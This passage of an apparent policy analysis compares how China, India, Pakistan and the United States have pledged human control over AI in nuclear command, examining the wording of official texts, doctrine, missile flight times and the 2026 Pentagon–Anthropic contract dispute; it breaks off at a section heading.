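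A third possibility is that the broader wording is meant to cover more weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Saalman's survey associates it with AI for precision guidance. The Lima sentence would cover only a decision to use such a missile with a nuclear warhead, while a rule for all relevant weapons could cover the missile itself. But until China says which weapons are relevant, nobody can show that it has broken the rule.

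### New wording in 2026

Documents from April 2026 show that China had kept the nuclear wording. In its report to the NPT review conference, the foreign ministry repeated that the two heads of state had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman's study had appeared two months earlier. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 overview lists only the 2024 and 2025 texts for China, which makes China's latest statement of the nuclear commitment look older than it is.

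The ministry presents no first use as its own standing commitment, but it mentions human control in a paragraph on relations with Russia and the United States, as something two leaders affirmed in November 2024. A Chinese diplomat could cite that paragraph as proof of current policy, or later describe it as a record of an understanding with a former US president.

China also made no attempt to turn the affirmation into a common rule. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) contains 25 proposals for the conference, including a treaty on no first use among the nuclear-weapon states, but none concerns AI. Under one, the conference would stress that no transparency or risk-reduction measure suits every state. Sun's speech did not mention AI either. Sun dismissed a proposed multilateral dialogue on nuclear arms control as an attempt to shift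 responsibility onto others and said China had no interest in it.

Xi and President Donald Trump met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI. Before their May summit in Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged them to go beyond launch decisions and plan for emergencies that AI errors might cause. The summit led to an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it. Trump said that the two had also discussed nuclear arms control, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that the Chinese statements did not support this.

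In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention human control of nuclear weapons. Xi said at the White House that the development of AI should be "always under human control", as quoted in DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI*, but he was talking about AI in general.

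After the latest exchange, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation, so this covers more than the Lima sentence. But the requirement is weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. VOA found no written statement from the meeting that included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi repeats that AI must remain under human control, but the passage does not mention military operations. Until a text appears, the Shenzhen agreement is known only from Bessent's description,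 and the 2024 Lima sentence remains China's most precise statement.

### Doctrine, secrecy or bargaining

*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) drew on confidential discussions with experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and concluded that each state's doctrine, military culture and civil-military relations affect how it brings AI into nuclear command. Under its no-first-use policy, China plans to retaliate after an attack, on orders from a single commission, so it gives up nothing useful by promising that humans, not a machine, will decide.

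A country committed to no first use should find it easy to promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it gives up little by doing so. However, China did not make that promise until 2024, in a joint statement with the United States. It abstained in 2025 when the UN voted on AI in nuclear command, and it has stayed out of the declarations on responsible military AI known as REAIM. No first use cannot explain this reluctance on its own.

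Secrecy explains more of this vagueness. Rust explains that China has regarded most risk-reduction measures as harmful, because information about a small arsenal helps an enemy to destroy it. The government presents its no-first-use pledge as the most practical form of transparency, and resists pressure to reveal capabilities or locations. A pledge that specified what software may do in early warning would reveal something about how the warning system works and how fast China could fire. The doctrine itself gives China this reason to be vague, since a minimum force depends on concealment more than a large one does. Secrecy does not explain why the nuclear sentence appeared in 2024, disappeared in 2025 and returned in 2026, because the sentence reveals nothing that an enemy could use.

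The timing fits the bargaining explanation better. Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to talk about nuclear arms when Xi agreed to the sentence, which gave Biden a result at their last meeting without opening Chinese forces to inspection. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that Beijing's main aim at the May 2026 summit was to change the vocabulary of the relationship. A government with that aim has reason to save a valued phrase for meetings between leaders. But this evidence is circumstantial, and China repeated the phrase in the April 2026 report without getting anything visible in return, which counts against the bargaining explanation.

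No first use therefore explains why China could accept human control over the decision, and the secrecy that protects a small force best explains why it has said nothing about the stages before that. Bargaining probably influenced when China spoke and to whom. Rust cites Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argued in 2025 that China may be becoming confident enough in the survival of its arsenal to engage in risk reduction. If Wu is right, a larger force should make China more willing to say which stages people control. If the new silos and satellites are instead meant for firing on warning, China will have more to hide about those stages, and outsiders will be able to infer less from its no-first-use pledge about how much time its leaders have.

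## India and Pakistan: opposite first-use policies and short flight times

India, like China, promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan refuses to make that promise because it relies on nuclear weapons to deter India's larger conventional forces. The two states share a border, and a ballistic missile could travel between their capitals in about seven minutes. Both have said that humans must decide on nuclear use, which suggests that first-use policy does not determine what a state promises about AI.

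### India: retaliation after a first strike

India published a summary of its doctrine on 4 January 2003, after a meeting of the cabinet's security committee. In it, the Prime Minister's Office (2003) commits India to a "credible minimum deterrent" and to using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory "or on Indian forces anywhere". The last phrase covers a strike on Indian troops who have crossed into Pakistan, where Pakistan would be most likely to use a short-range weapon. India's retaliation would be "massive" and designed to inflict unacceptable damage.

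India also keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack. This exception makes its pledge weaker than China's, but it does not require a decision within minutes. Leaders would first have to find out how large the attack was and who carried it out, which could take days.

Only India's Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out the decision, and a military commander-in-chief manages the forces. A council has an advantage over a single leader because several people can question a warning or recommendation. But it takes longer to assemble, and one warhead on New Delhi could kill most of its members.

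The main problem for India, which plans to ride out an attack before retaliating, is ensuring that someone still has the authority to order retaliation, and a working link to the forces, after the capital has been hit. In 2003 the security committee approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities" but gave no details. A 1999 draft doctrine, which never became policy, was more explicit. As reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, it required forces and command to survive both a surprise attack and repeated attempts to wear them down. The draft gave the authority to release weapons to the prime minister "or the designated successor(s)". The 2003 text gives it to the Political Council instead and does not specify who would act if the council were dead.

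Massive retaliation at least keeps the decision simple. Planners can prepare a strike on fixed targets in peacetime, so the surviving leaders would not need software to find new targets or rank finely graded options. They would still need to know who had attacked, which weapons were left and whether an order could reach those weapons. AI could help with the last two, for example by finding a working route through a damaged network.

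### Pakistan: nuclear weapons in a conventional war

Pakistan has never published a comparable text, so analysts have to piece its doctrine together from official remarks. For years it neither accepted nor rejected no first use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) says that President Asif Ali Zardari seemed to accept the idea in 2008 and that the military pushed back. In May 2024, according to Dawn, Khalid Kidwai told a seminar that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy" and repeated the sentence for emphasis. Kidwai is a retired general who used to run the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal, and now advises the National Command Authority, the council that oversees it.

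Pakistan officially calls its approach full spectrum deterrence, which means having a nuclear response to every level of attack, including a conventional one. *Pakistan to maintain full spectrum deterrence capability* (Yousuf, 2015) reports that the National Command Authority, after a meeting in September 2015, justified the policy by citing "growing conventional asymmetry" with India. Like India, Pakistan still describes its arsenal as a credible minimum deterrent. *Denying Space for War in South Asia* (Kazmi, 2026) argues that the doctrine has not changed and that full spectrum deterrence only gives the minimum its "operational meaning". Kazmi is a retired brigadier who has directed arms control affairs at the Strategic Plans Division, so this is close to an official reading. India uses "minimum" to mean enough weapons to retaliate, while Pakistan also includes weapons for the battlefield.

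Pakistan's missiles have ranges from 60 to 2,750 kilometres, according to the Stimson Center's *25 Years After Kargil*. Pakistan developed the shortest-range ones in response to Cold Start, an Indian army concept for quick, limited ground attacks that would not threaten Pakistan's survival. In Dawn's *Pak N capabilities ensure sovereignty against external threats*, Kidwai calls these tactical weapons "weapons of peace" because he reasons that India will not start a limited war if it might turn nuclear at once. An Indian diplomat, however, told the UN that "if there is any nuclear escalation it will be by Pakistan", according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2025).

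### Dispersal and the pressure to delegate

A missile with a range of 60 kilometres has to be near the front. If its launcher stands 20 kilometres behind the line and the defence breaks, an armoured column moving at 20 kilometres an hour could reach it in an hour, and Indian aircraft could destroy it sooner. The threat is believable only if Pakistan can fire the weapon before losing it, so Pakistan must decide early how far to release it.

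Pakistan could keep the warheads in central storage until the leadership decides to use them. That gives the leadership the most control, but the warheads might arrive too late. It could instead send complete weapons to the front and withhold the codes or orders needed to fire them. Crews would be ready but would depend on a radio link that India might jam. Or it could pre-delegate, telling a commander in advance to fire if, say, enemy tanks cross a certain river and headquarters does not answer. This is the most reliable way to fire in time, but also the most likely to start a nuclear war the leadership did not want.

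It is not publicly known whether Pakistan would delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons in a war or keep it central. After a meeting of the National Command Authority, the Press Information Department reported that the Authority had "full confidence" in its command and control systems, but this does not show what would happen to central control once the weapons had left storage. The existence of short-range missiles does not imply pre-delegation, because the leadership could disperse them and still keep the launch decision to itself. Geography and the missiles' short range create pressure to delegate, and that pressure would grow if a war went badly.

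AI could affect such a decision without being part of the nuclear command system. To decide whether a conventional defeat justifies nuclear use, Pakistan's leaders would need to know how far Indian forces had advanced, how quickly they were moving and how much of Pakistan's army was left. This information comes from conventional command networks. In a study of Pakistan's nuclear command, Khan (2024) writes that integrating nuclear and conventional force plans is a significant priority and that Pakistan has worked since its 1998 tests to bring the two command systems together. If an AI program that tracks tanks overstated an Indian breakthrough, the error could give Pakistan's leaders a false reason to use a nuclear weapon. A rule that applied only to AI in nuclear command would not cover that program.

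### Why warning adds little

Physics sets the flight times. For an ideal missile on its most efficient path over flat ground, the time T depends only on the distance R and the acceleration of gravity g:

T = √(2R/g)

The table applies this formula to the shortest distance and adjusts the other two for the Earth's curve. The engine burn and air resistance might add as much as a minute, and a flatter path would shorten the flight.

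| Distance | Example | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km | Maximum range of Pakistan's shortest-range missile | 2 minutes |
| 690 km | Islamabad to New Delhi | 6½ minutes |
| 2,750 km | Maximum range of Pakistan's longest-range missile | 14 minutes |

In Blair's timetable for the United States, officers are still trying to reach the president six and a half minutes after an enemy launch. Even with the president already on the line, the steps other than deliberation take ten minutes. A government in New Delhi or Islamabad working at American speed therefore could not fire before a missile from the other capital landed. It could barely fire before a missile from the maximum range landed, and only if its leader were already on the line and decided within four minutes. Truck-mounted missiles would probably take longer to launch than American silo missiles.

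Cruise missiles are slower, but their targets may get no more warning. At 900 kilometres an hour, one would take 46 minutes to cover the distance between the capitals. But a radar on a 20-metre mast cannot detect a missile flying at a height of 50 metres until it is within about 50 kilometres, which leaves roughly three minutes. An airborne radar can detect it from further away, if one is in the air and pointed in the right direction.

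When India released its doctrine in 2003, Dawn noted widespread fears that India and its nuclear neighbours would have only "a fraction" of the time that Washington and Moscow had in the Cold War. It added that the announcement did not address these fears.

A few minutes' warning is still useful because a leader may reach a shelter and a successor elsewhere can be alerted. But better software cannot give leaders time for a considered decision to launch. Even with instant assessment, the remaining steps in Blair's timetable would take longer than a missile's flight between the capitals. Leaders would therefore have to make the important decisions, such as whether to disperse weapons or move leaders, before any launch, using intelligence about the other side's preparations. For Pakistan, these decisions include whether to use nuclear weapons first.

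### What the May 2025 conflict showed

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. Ahmad (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, accused India of using dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Ahmad called it the first use of such capabilities by one nuclear-armed state against another. Ahmad spoke for one party to the conflict and did not name the missiles.

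If it is right, the fighting raised a problem that the false alarms of the Cold War did not. In 1979 and 1980, American officers had to find out whether any missiles were coming. In a war with dual-capable missiles, the missiles are real, but radar data cannot show whether they carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Suppose that leaders put the chance that any given missile is nuclear at 1 in 1,000. Even a program that identified the type of missile perfectly would not change that estimate if the same type carries both kinds of warhead. Leaders would have to rely on the political situation, the targets and any sign that the enemy had moved its warheads, or wait for the missile to land.

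Pakistan's leaders evidently did not take the missiles for a nuclear attack. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, writes that Pakistan did not convene its National Command Authority, despite early reports and rumours that it had. So although each missile flew for minutes, each government had days to judge how far the other meant to go. The false reports could still have misled an intelligence analyst, or a program that sorts news reports, because a meeting of the body that controls nuclear weapons is the sort of sign either would look for.

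### India's statements on AI, 2018 to 2026

For years India said almost nothing official about AI in nuclear command. Saalman reports that in 2018 a defence ministry task force mentioned nuclear warfare as one area for AI but gave no specifics, and that the ministry's long 2022 survey of military AI did not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the UN whom Saalman interviewed showed a "concerted refusal to engage" on the subject. Retired officers were more open. One of them, Prakash Menon, urged India in 2023 to declare that AI would not launch nuclear weapons autonomously.

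India had broken this silence by 21 October 2025, four months before Saalman's study was published, though the study does not mention the change. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, Ray (2025) told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that AI in nuclear command "raises questions" and that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". A few weeks later India (2025) abstained on a resolution on the subject, explaining that AI might also improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

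The statement that drew more attention came on 24 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Arms Control Association quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", and the state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) paraphrased him in almost the same words. But the official text (India 2026) only repeats the sentence from the previous October, introduced by "we have clarified that". "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include raising the alert, dispersing launchers and choosing targets, while the official wording, "the decision to use" them, covers a single step. Misri may have departed from his text, but the narrower version is the safer guide to India's position because India had used it twice before.

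India returned to the subject in the First Committee on 19 October 2026. News India Times (2026) quotes Manish Tewari, the member of parliament who spoke for India, as endorsing the principle that nuclear use is a decision that "should be taken by humans". The change from "would" in India's earlier wording to "should" turns a description of its own practice into a principle for every nuclear-armed state, though it is slightly less definite about what India itself will do.

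In the same speech Tewari offered to turn India's policies of no first use and non-use against states without nuclear weapons into multilateral legal arrangements. News India Times called this a "pivotal move", but Ray had made the same offer a year earlier. Tewari's offer did not cover human control, which remained a principle with no proposed legal text. A treaty on no first use would have to settle whether India could keep its exception for biological and chemical attacks. The exception does not appear in Ray's statement or the February text.

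Indian analysts do not expect the promise to constrain India much in the near future. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the New Delhi think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because politicians keep firm control of the weapons and India's defence AI sector is young. It also warns India against "doctrinal rigidity" and recommends upgrading nuclear command to protect a second strike, which helps explain why India refuses to rule out AI at earlier stages.

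### Pakistan's statements on AI

Pakistan took up military AI earlier, proposing in 2023 that the Conference on Disarmament add it to its agenda. In 2024 Pakistan endorsed the REAIM Blueprint for Action, which India did not endorse. In a later submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" (decisions to use the weapons), supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

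The submission proposes that states negotiate a commitment to keep these decisions under human control. It also calls for a ban on using AI to manipulate data or target nuclear command systems, and for limits on AI capabilities that could be used to strike first. Pakistan repeated two of these points at the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions on nuclear use "must remain under human control" and that AI must never target nuclear command, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns nuclear weapons must remain under 'human control'* (2026). Shah also warned that AI shortens the time for human judgement in a crisis.

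Pakistan's military position helps to explain these additions. Its conventional forces are smaller than India's, so it has reason to worry that AI will help India find its weapons or cut off its leaders. In the submission, Pakistan warns that AI-aided surveillance may give a state false confidence that it could destroy another's second-strike forces. It also warns that automated conventional weapons could make it harder to keep a conventional war from becoming nuclear. Pakistan does not discuss how its own short-range weapons add to that danger.

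### Opposite doctrines, one principle

India and Pakistan both promise human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although India rejects first use and Pakistan depends on the threat of it. First-use policy therefore does not determine whether a state makes this promise, nor does it predict how broad the promise will be. Pakistan endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, which asks for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, while India has promised human control only over the decision itself. Yet India should find it easier than Pakistan to promise human control over warning and planning as well, because it plans to wait until it has suffered an attack. The Blueprint is not binding, and Pakistan's own later statements use the narrower wording, so the two countries differ in their diplomatic commitments but may not differ in practice.

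The agreement could have several causes. Accepting the principle requires little of either government, because neither is known to want a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both also want recognition. Ray called India a "responsible nuclear-weapon State", and the National Command Authority calls Pakistan a "responsible nuclear state". Neither is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so each has a reason to adopt the language of the five states that are. The short flight times between them also make launching on warning impractical for both, whatever they say about first use.

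Even where doctrine does not affect the pledge of human control, it still affects which part of the command system comes under the most strain. In India that part is the succession after a first strike, and in Pakistan it is the release of short-range weapons before defeat. The shared principle that a human decides on nuclear use addresses neither problem, because an Indian official acting for a Political Council whose members had been killed would satisfy it, and so would a Pakistani officer firing under orders given days earlier.

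## The United States: keeping every option open with a human in the loop

An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to reach the United States, several times as long as a missile flying between Islamabad and New Delhi. American governments have used that time to give the president as many choices as possible. The president may strike first or second, before or after enemy warheads land, with one weapon or hundreds. The latest formal statement of this doctrine is the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. In 2026 the Trump administration chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). On 24 November two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on it, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

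### Why so many options require so much information

In the posture review, the department reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" that threaten the vital interests of the United States or its allies. It considered and rejected both a no-first-use pledge and a "sole purpose" declaration, under which nuclear weapons would serve only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. Its reason was that rivals are building non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. A president might therefore have to establish who carried out a biological or large conventional attack and judge whether it justifies a nuclear reply. Missile-warning satellites would be little help. Most of the evidence would come from ordinary military intelligence, where the Pentagon already uses AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military technology, report that AI supported intelligence analysis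 and planning in recent operations in Iran. As in Pakistan, AI outside the nuclear command system could influence a decision on whether to use nuclear weapons first.

The department wrote that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but "does not rely on" it, because its forces can withstand a first strike, and that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The Pentagon therefore considers the case Blair describes, with seven minutes to decide, unlikely. But even if the president may never use the option, keeping it requires a warning system just as fast as if the whole strategy depended on it.

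The department also wants options tailored to each adversary, from a single low-yield warhead on a submarine missile to a full-scale strike. If planners sort an enemy's targets into 10 groups, each of which the president can strike or spare, there are about a thousand possible combinations. With 20 groups there are more than a million, not counting the choices of weapons and timing. Staff can prepare only a few of these plans in peacetime and must adapt them in a crisis. Software is well suited to that work.

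The strategy review will probably add to the list. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said it would look at limited options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Judging whether an option has that chance requires predicting how Moscow or Beijing would respond, and software has very few past crises to learn from. In Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley object to the whole approach, arguing that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable" and that this makes a catastrophic war more likely.

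A further requirement, known as damage limitation, calls for destroying as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before they can be launched. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the National Security Council, explains in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* why this uses up warheads. If intelligence about a missile truck in a forest is slightly out of date, planners may assign two or three weapons to it. With a chance p that one warhead destroys the truck, and misses that are independent of each other, the chance that n warheads destroy it is

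1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one warhead has a 50% chance of success, two have a 75% chance and four about 94%. If better tracking raised the chance for one warhead to 90%, it would do almost as well as four at 50%. This calculation overstates the benefit of extra warheads, because all of them miss if the truck has driven out of the area. Current data on its position therefore help more than extra warheads, which is a strong reason to want AI for tracking. Colby reportedly hopes to give damage limitation less weight. That would weaken this reason, but the new limited options would increase the need for software that compares plans.

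All this information has to reach the president, who, Saalman notes, takes advice from the defense secretary and senior commanders but makes the decision alone. A council could divide the material among its members, but a president has to rely on a summary. The less time the president has, the more the decision depends on the person or system that wrote the summary.

Scharre and Depp judge that the use of AI in nuclear command is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattack continues.

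### The sentence of 2022

In the posture review, the department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise comes at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, just after the passage on launch under attack.

Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021, while working at the White House, he suggested ruling out AI for nuclear decisions. He recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way, and he thinks it got into the review partly because they had "bigger fish to fry". If he is right, officials accepted the pledge because it forbade nothing they wanted to do. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to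 greatly benefit early warning.

The wording still goes well beyond what he had suggested. Its reach depends on a few words.

The word "informing" extends the promise to the stages before the decision. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the functions of the American system as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Situation monitoring, which covers information on forces and possible targets, plainly informs the president. Planning does too, because the president chooses from the planners' options, but planners do much of this work years before any crisis. The department has not explained whether the promise covers that earlier work.

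The word "critical" could narrow the pledge again. Suppose a program removes clutter from radar data before an officer sees it, discarding thousands of echoes an hour, too many for anyone to approve one by one. If the Pentagon considers this filtering critical, it is already breaking its pledge. If it doesn't, the pledge would not apply even when the program discarded the track of a real missile or left in a false one, and the human would be in the loop only for the data the program let through.

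The promise also does not specify who the human must be or what that person must be able to check. A junior operator who confirms a warning because the screen is green would satisfy it, and so would an experienced officer who compares the raw satellite and radar data.

"Executing" covers carrying out the order. Vaddi sees a difficulty here, because a president approves an option rather than each target in it. If the United States one day had autonomous weapons waiting near the battlefield, a single approval of "option 1A" could send them all to find and strike their targets. Vaddi stresses that no American nuclear weapon works this way today. Under a strict reading, choosing what to hit is surely an action critical to execution, so a person would have to approve each target, while under a loose reading the president's approval covers everything that follows.

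The promise covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, but it is unclear whether "initiate" refers to every strike in a war or only the first. McGuire, speaking as a former official, assumes that once nuclear weapons are in use, leaders will have delegated many decisions and AI may be making some of them, "potentially even including employment decisions, but not the initial one". That expectation is hard to reconcile with the promise's opening words, "in all cases", which allow no exception for a war already under way.

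Finally, the sentence refers only to decisions "by the President", so it does not literally apply to an officer who directs nuclear operations from an airborne command post after the centres on the ground have failed. Nobody has proposed using this gap to put a computer in charge, and American procedures would still require people to launch the weapons. But advocates of automation usually argue that it would be needed if the capital were destroyed.

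### What Congress and later officials wrote

Congress adopted its own wording in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, supports using AI in early warning, strategic communications and planning. It also makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use.

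"Positive human actions" is clearer than "in the loop" because it means a person has to do something, such as turn a key. A system that launched unless an officer stopped it would not meet this requirement. But Congress applied the requirement only to execution, not to warning or planning, where it encouraged the use of AI. The section also protects the checking of orders from "command authorities", which matters if software ever helps crews decide whether a launch message is genuine.

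Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* presents the section as a guarantee that final authorisation stays under human control. Encode is an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, and its description goes further than the text, which assumes the president's decision and covers how it is carried out. Congress also wrote "should not" and attached no penalty or reporting duty. In 2023, members of both houses introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on a launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control". Still, because only Congress can repeal a statute, the section is harder to undo than a sentence in a posture review, which a president can drop unilaterally.

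For more than a year after the administration changed in January 2025, it was unclear whether the 2022 promise still held. Saalman wrote in February 2026 that nobody had explicitly overturned it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated it word for word to the Senate in March 2025, adding that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He had also said in a speech in October 2024 that AI must never make "those decisions for us". A commander's testimony is good evidence of current practice, but it does not bind a president.

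In its May 2026 national report to the NPT review conference, the administration promised that a human would always stay in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The United States told the conference that it had held a side event to discuss the report.

The new version leaves out "all actions critical to". This could broaden the promise to cover everything that informs the president, not only the critical parts. It could also weaken the promise, since one person somewhere in the process might be enough, whereas the old text required a person for every critical action. The drafters were probably shortening a familiar sentence. The difference would matter only if the Pentagon wanted to automate one step of the warning process and argued that a human at the next step satisfied the pledge.

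The table compares the American texts, along with the sentence agreed with China.

| Text | Warning and options | President's decision | Carrying out the order | Ending nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture review, 2022 | Critical actions | Taken for granted | Critical actions | Yes |
| Affirmation with China, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | Taken for granted | Yes | Not mentioned |
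| National report, 2026 | Yes | Taken for granted | Yes | Yes |

Only the joint affirmation with China directly states that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other texts leave this implicit because the president already has sole authority to order their use.

Later measures have added little. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* concerns AI research at the agency that builds American warheads, not human control. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has recommended new air- and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, said in August that declaratory policy would stay the same.

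The administration is much less willing to accept rules made by others. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the UN First Committee as it was considering a resolution on AI in nuclear command, called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". It praised AI for improving commanders' awareness and did not mention nuclear command. The statement objected to international control of AI in general, so it is compatible with the promise that Washington repeated seven months later, but it suggests that the United States will want to interpret that promise for itself.

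### The dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in early 2026 produced a looser version of the promise. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that can attack without human oversight, WBUR (2026) reports.

A defence official cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that the Pentagon's technology chief asked at a meeting in January whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile fired at the United States. The official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect replied, "You could call us and we'd work it out" (Futurism's wording, from its summary of a Washington Post report). Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to the use of Claude in missile defence.

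According to Mediafax's *Trump rupe relațiile federale cu Anthropic*, a Romanian account of the affair, US officials also said they had no intention of letting AI decide on its own to launch nuclear weapons and that there would always be a human in the loop. The first part of this assurance is far narrower than the posture review. It would allow an AI to write the warning, rank the responses and recommend one, as long as the president then approved the recommendation. The officials were defending themselves in a contract dispute and probably not trying to restate doctrine, and the national report in May returned to the broader wording.

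At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation, according to reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

The nuclear example was an odd test of the disagreement. Shooting down a missile is not nuclear use, so the human-in-the-loop pledge does not cover it, and the interception may have to be largely automatic. But the president would be deciding whether to retaliate at the same time, perhaps from the same tracking data, so a program approved for missile defence could end up informing a nuclear decision. Software that summarises warnings or ranks nuclear options is the use that most needs a rule, but it was not in dispute. Neither of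 Anthropic's limits mentions it, and section 1638 encourages AI in early warning and planning.

### Human judgment for conventional weapons, a human in the loop for nuclear ones

In January 2023, three months after publishing the posture review, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft it, has explained that it deliberately avoids the word "loop". In Saalman's summary, he argues that the word falsely implies that somebody oversees a weapon continuously from launch to impact. A State Department advisory board objected to the term "human control" for the same reason. People launch precision-guided weapons, but many then steer themselves to the target unsupervised.

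"Judgment" refers to the decision to use a weapon, made by someone who understands what it is likely to do. A commander can therefore send out a weapon that will pick its own target within set limits. The Pentagon wants that freedom because conventional battles may involve many fast engagements and unreliable radio links.

A nuclear missile also flies without supervision, and nobody can call it back. For nuclear weapons, "in the loop" therefore has to mean that people approve the steps up to launch, rather than oversee the weapon until impact. This requirement barely restricts the military, because there are few such decisions and the president makes them. McGuire adds that a fully autonomous nuclear weapon might offer only a marginal advantage over the missiles and crewed aircraft the United States already has, so a ban could be worth more than the weapon.

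The two standards conflict in equipment used for both conventional and nuclear missions. The F-35A fighter can carry ordinary bombs or the B61-12 nuclear bomb, and American bombers also have both roles. Under the judgment standard, software in the aircraft may find targets and propose an attack on a conventional mission, but the same aircraft comes under the stricter pledge on a nuclear one. The difficulty is manageable because the pilot can still refuse to release the bomb, although the pilot may be relying on the same target-recognition program in both cases.

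Keeping a human in the loop is harder with cruise missiles, which have no pilot. The Navy plans to field a nuclear-capable sea-launched cruise missile by 2032. If engineers gave a conventional missile software to choose among targets on arrival, they would be tempted to reuse it in a nuclear one. Section 1638 might permit this, since a sailor would have taken a positive action by launching the missile. The 2022 wording would probably forbid it, because the choice of target is critical to executing the president's decision. Saalman's survey also includes AI-piloted aircraft that could accompany nuclear platforms. The judgment standard could apply to such a drone while the nuclear pledge applies to the bomber it protects.

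Conventional attacks on nuclear targets are the most serious problem. Vaddi suggests that a loitering conventional weapon could destroy a mobile launcher faster than a nuclear missile could, which would free a nuclear warhead for another target. The posture review encourages combining nuclear and non-nuclear forces in this way. The looser standard would apply because the weapon is conventional, even though Beijing or Moscow might see the attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it. The Pentagon could fix this by applying the stricter rule to any strike on an opponent's nuclear forces, whatever the warhead. Commanders would then need to know which targets are nuclear, which is difficult when an opponent's missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

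### Sole authority and accountability

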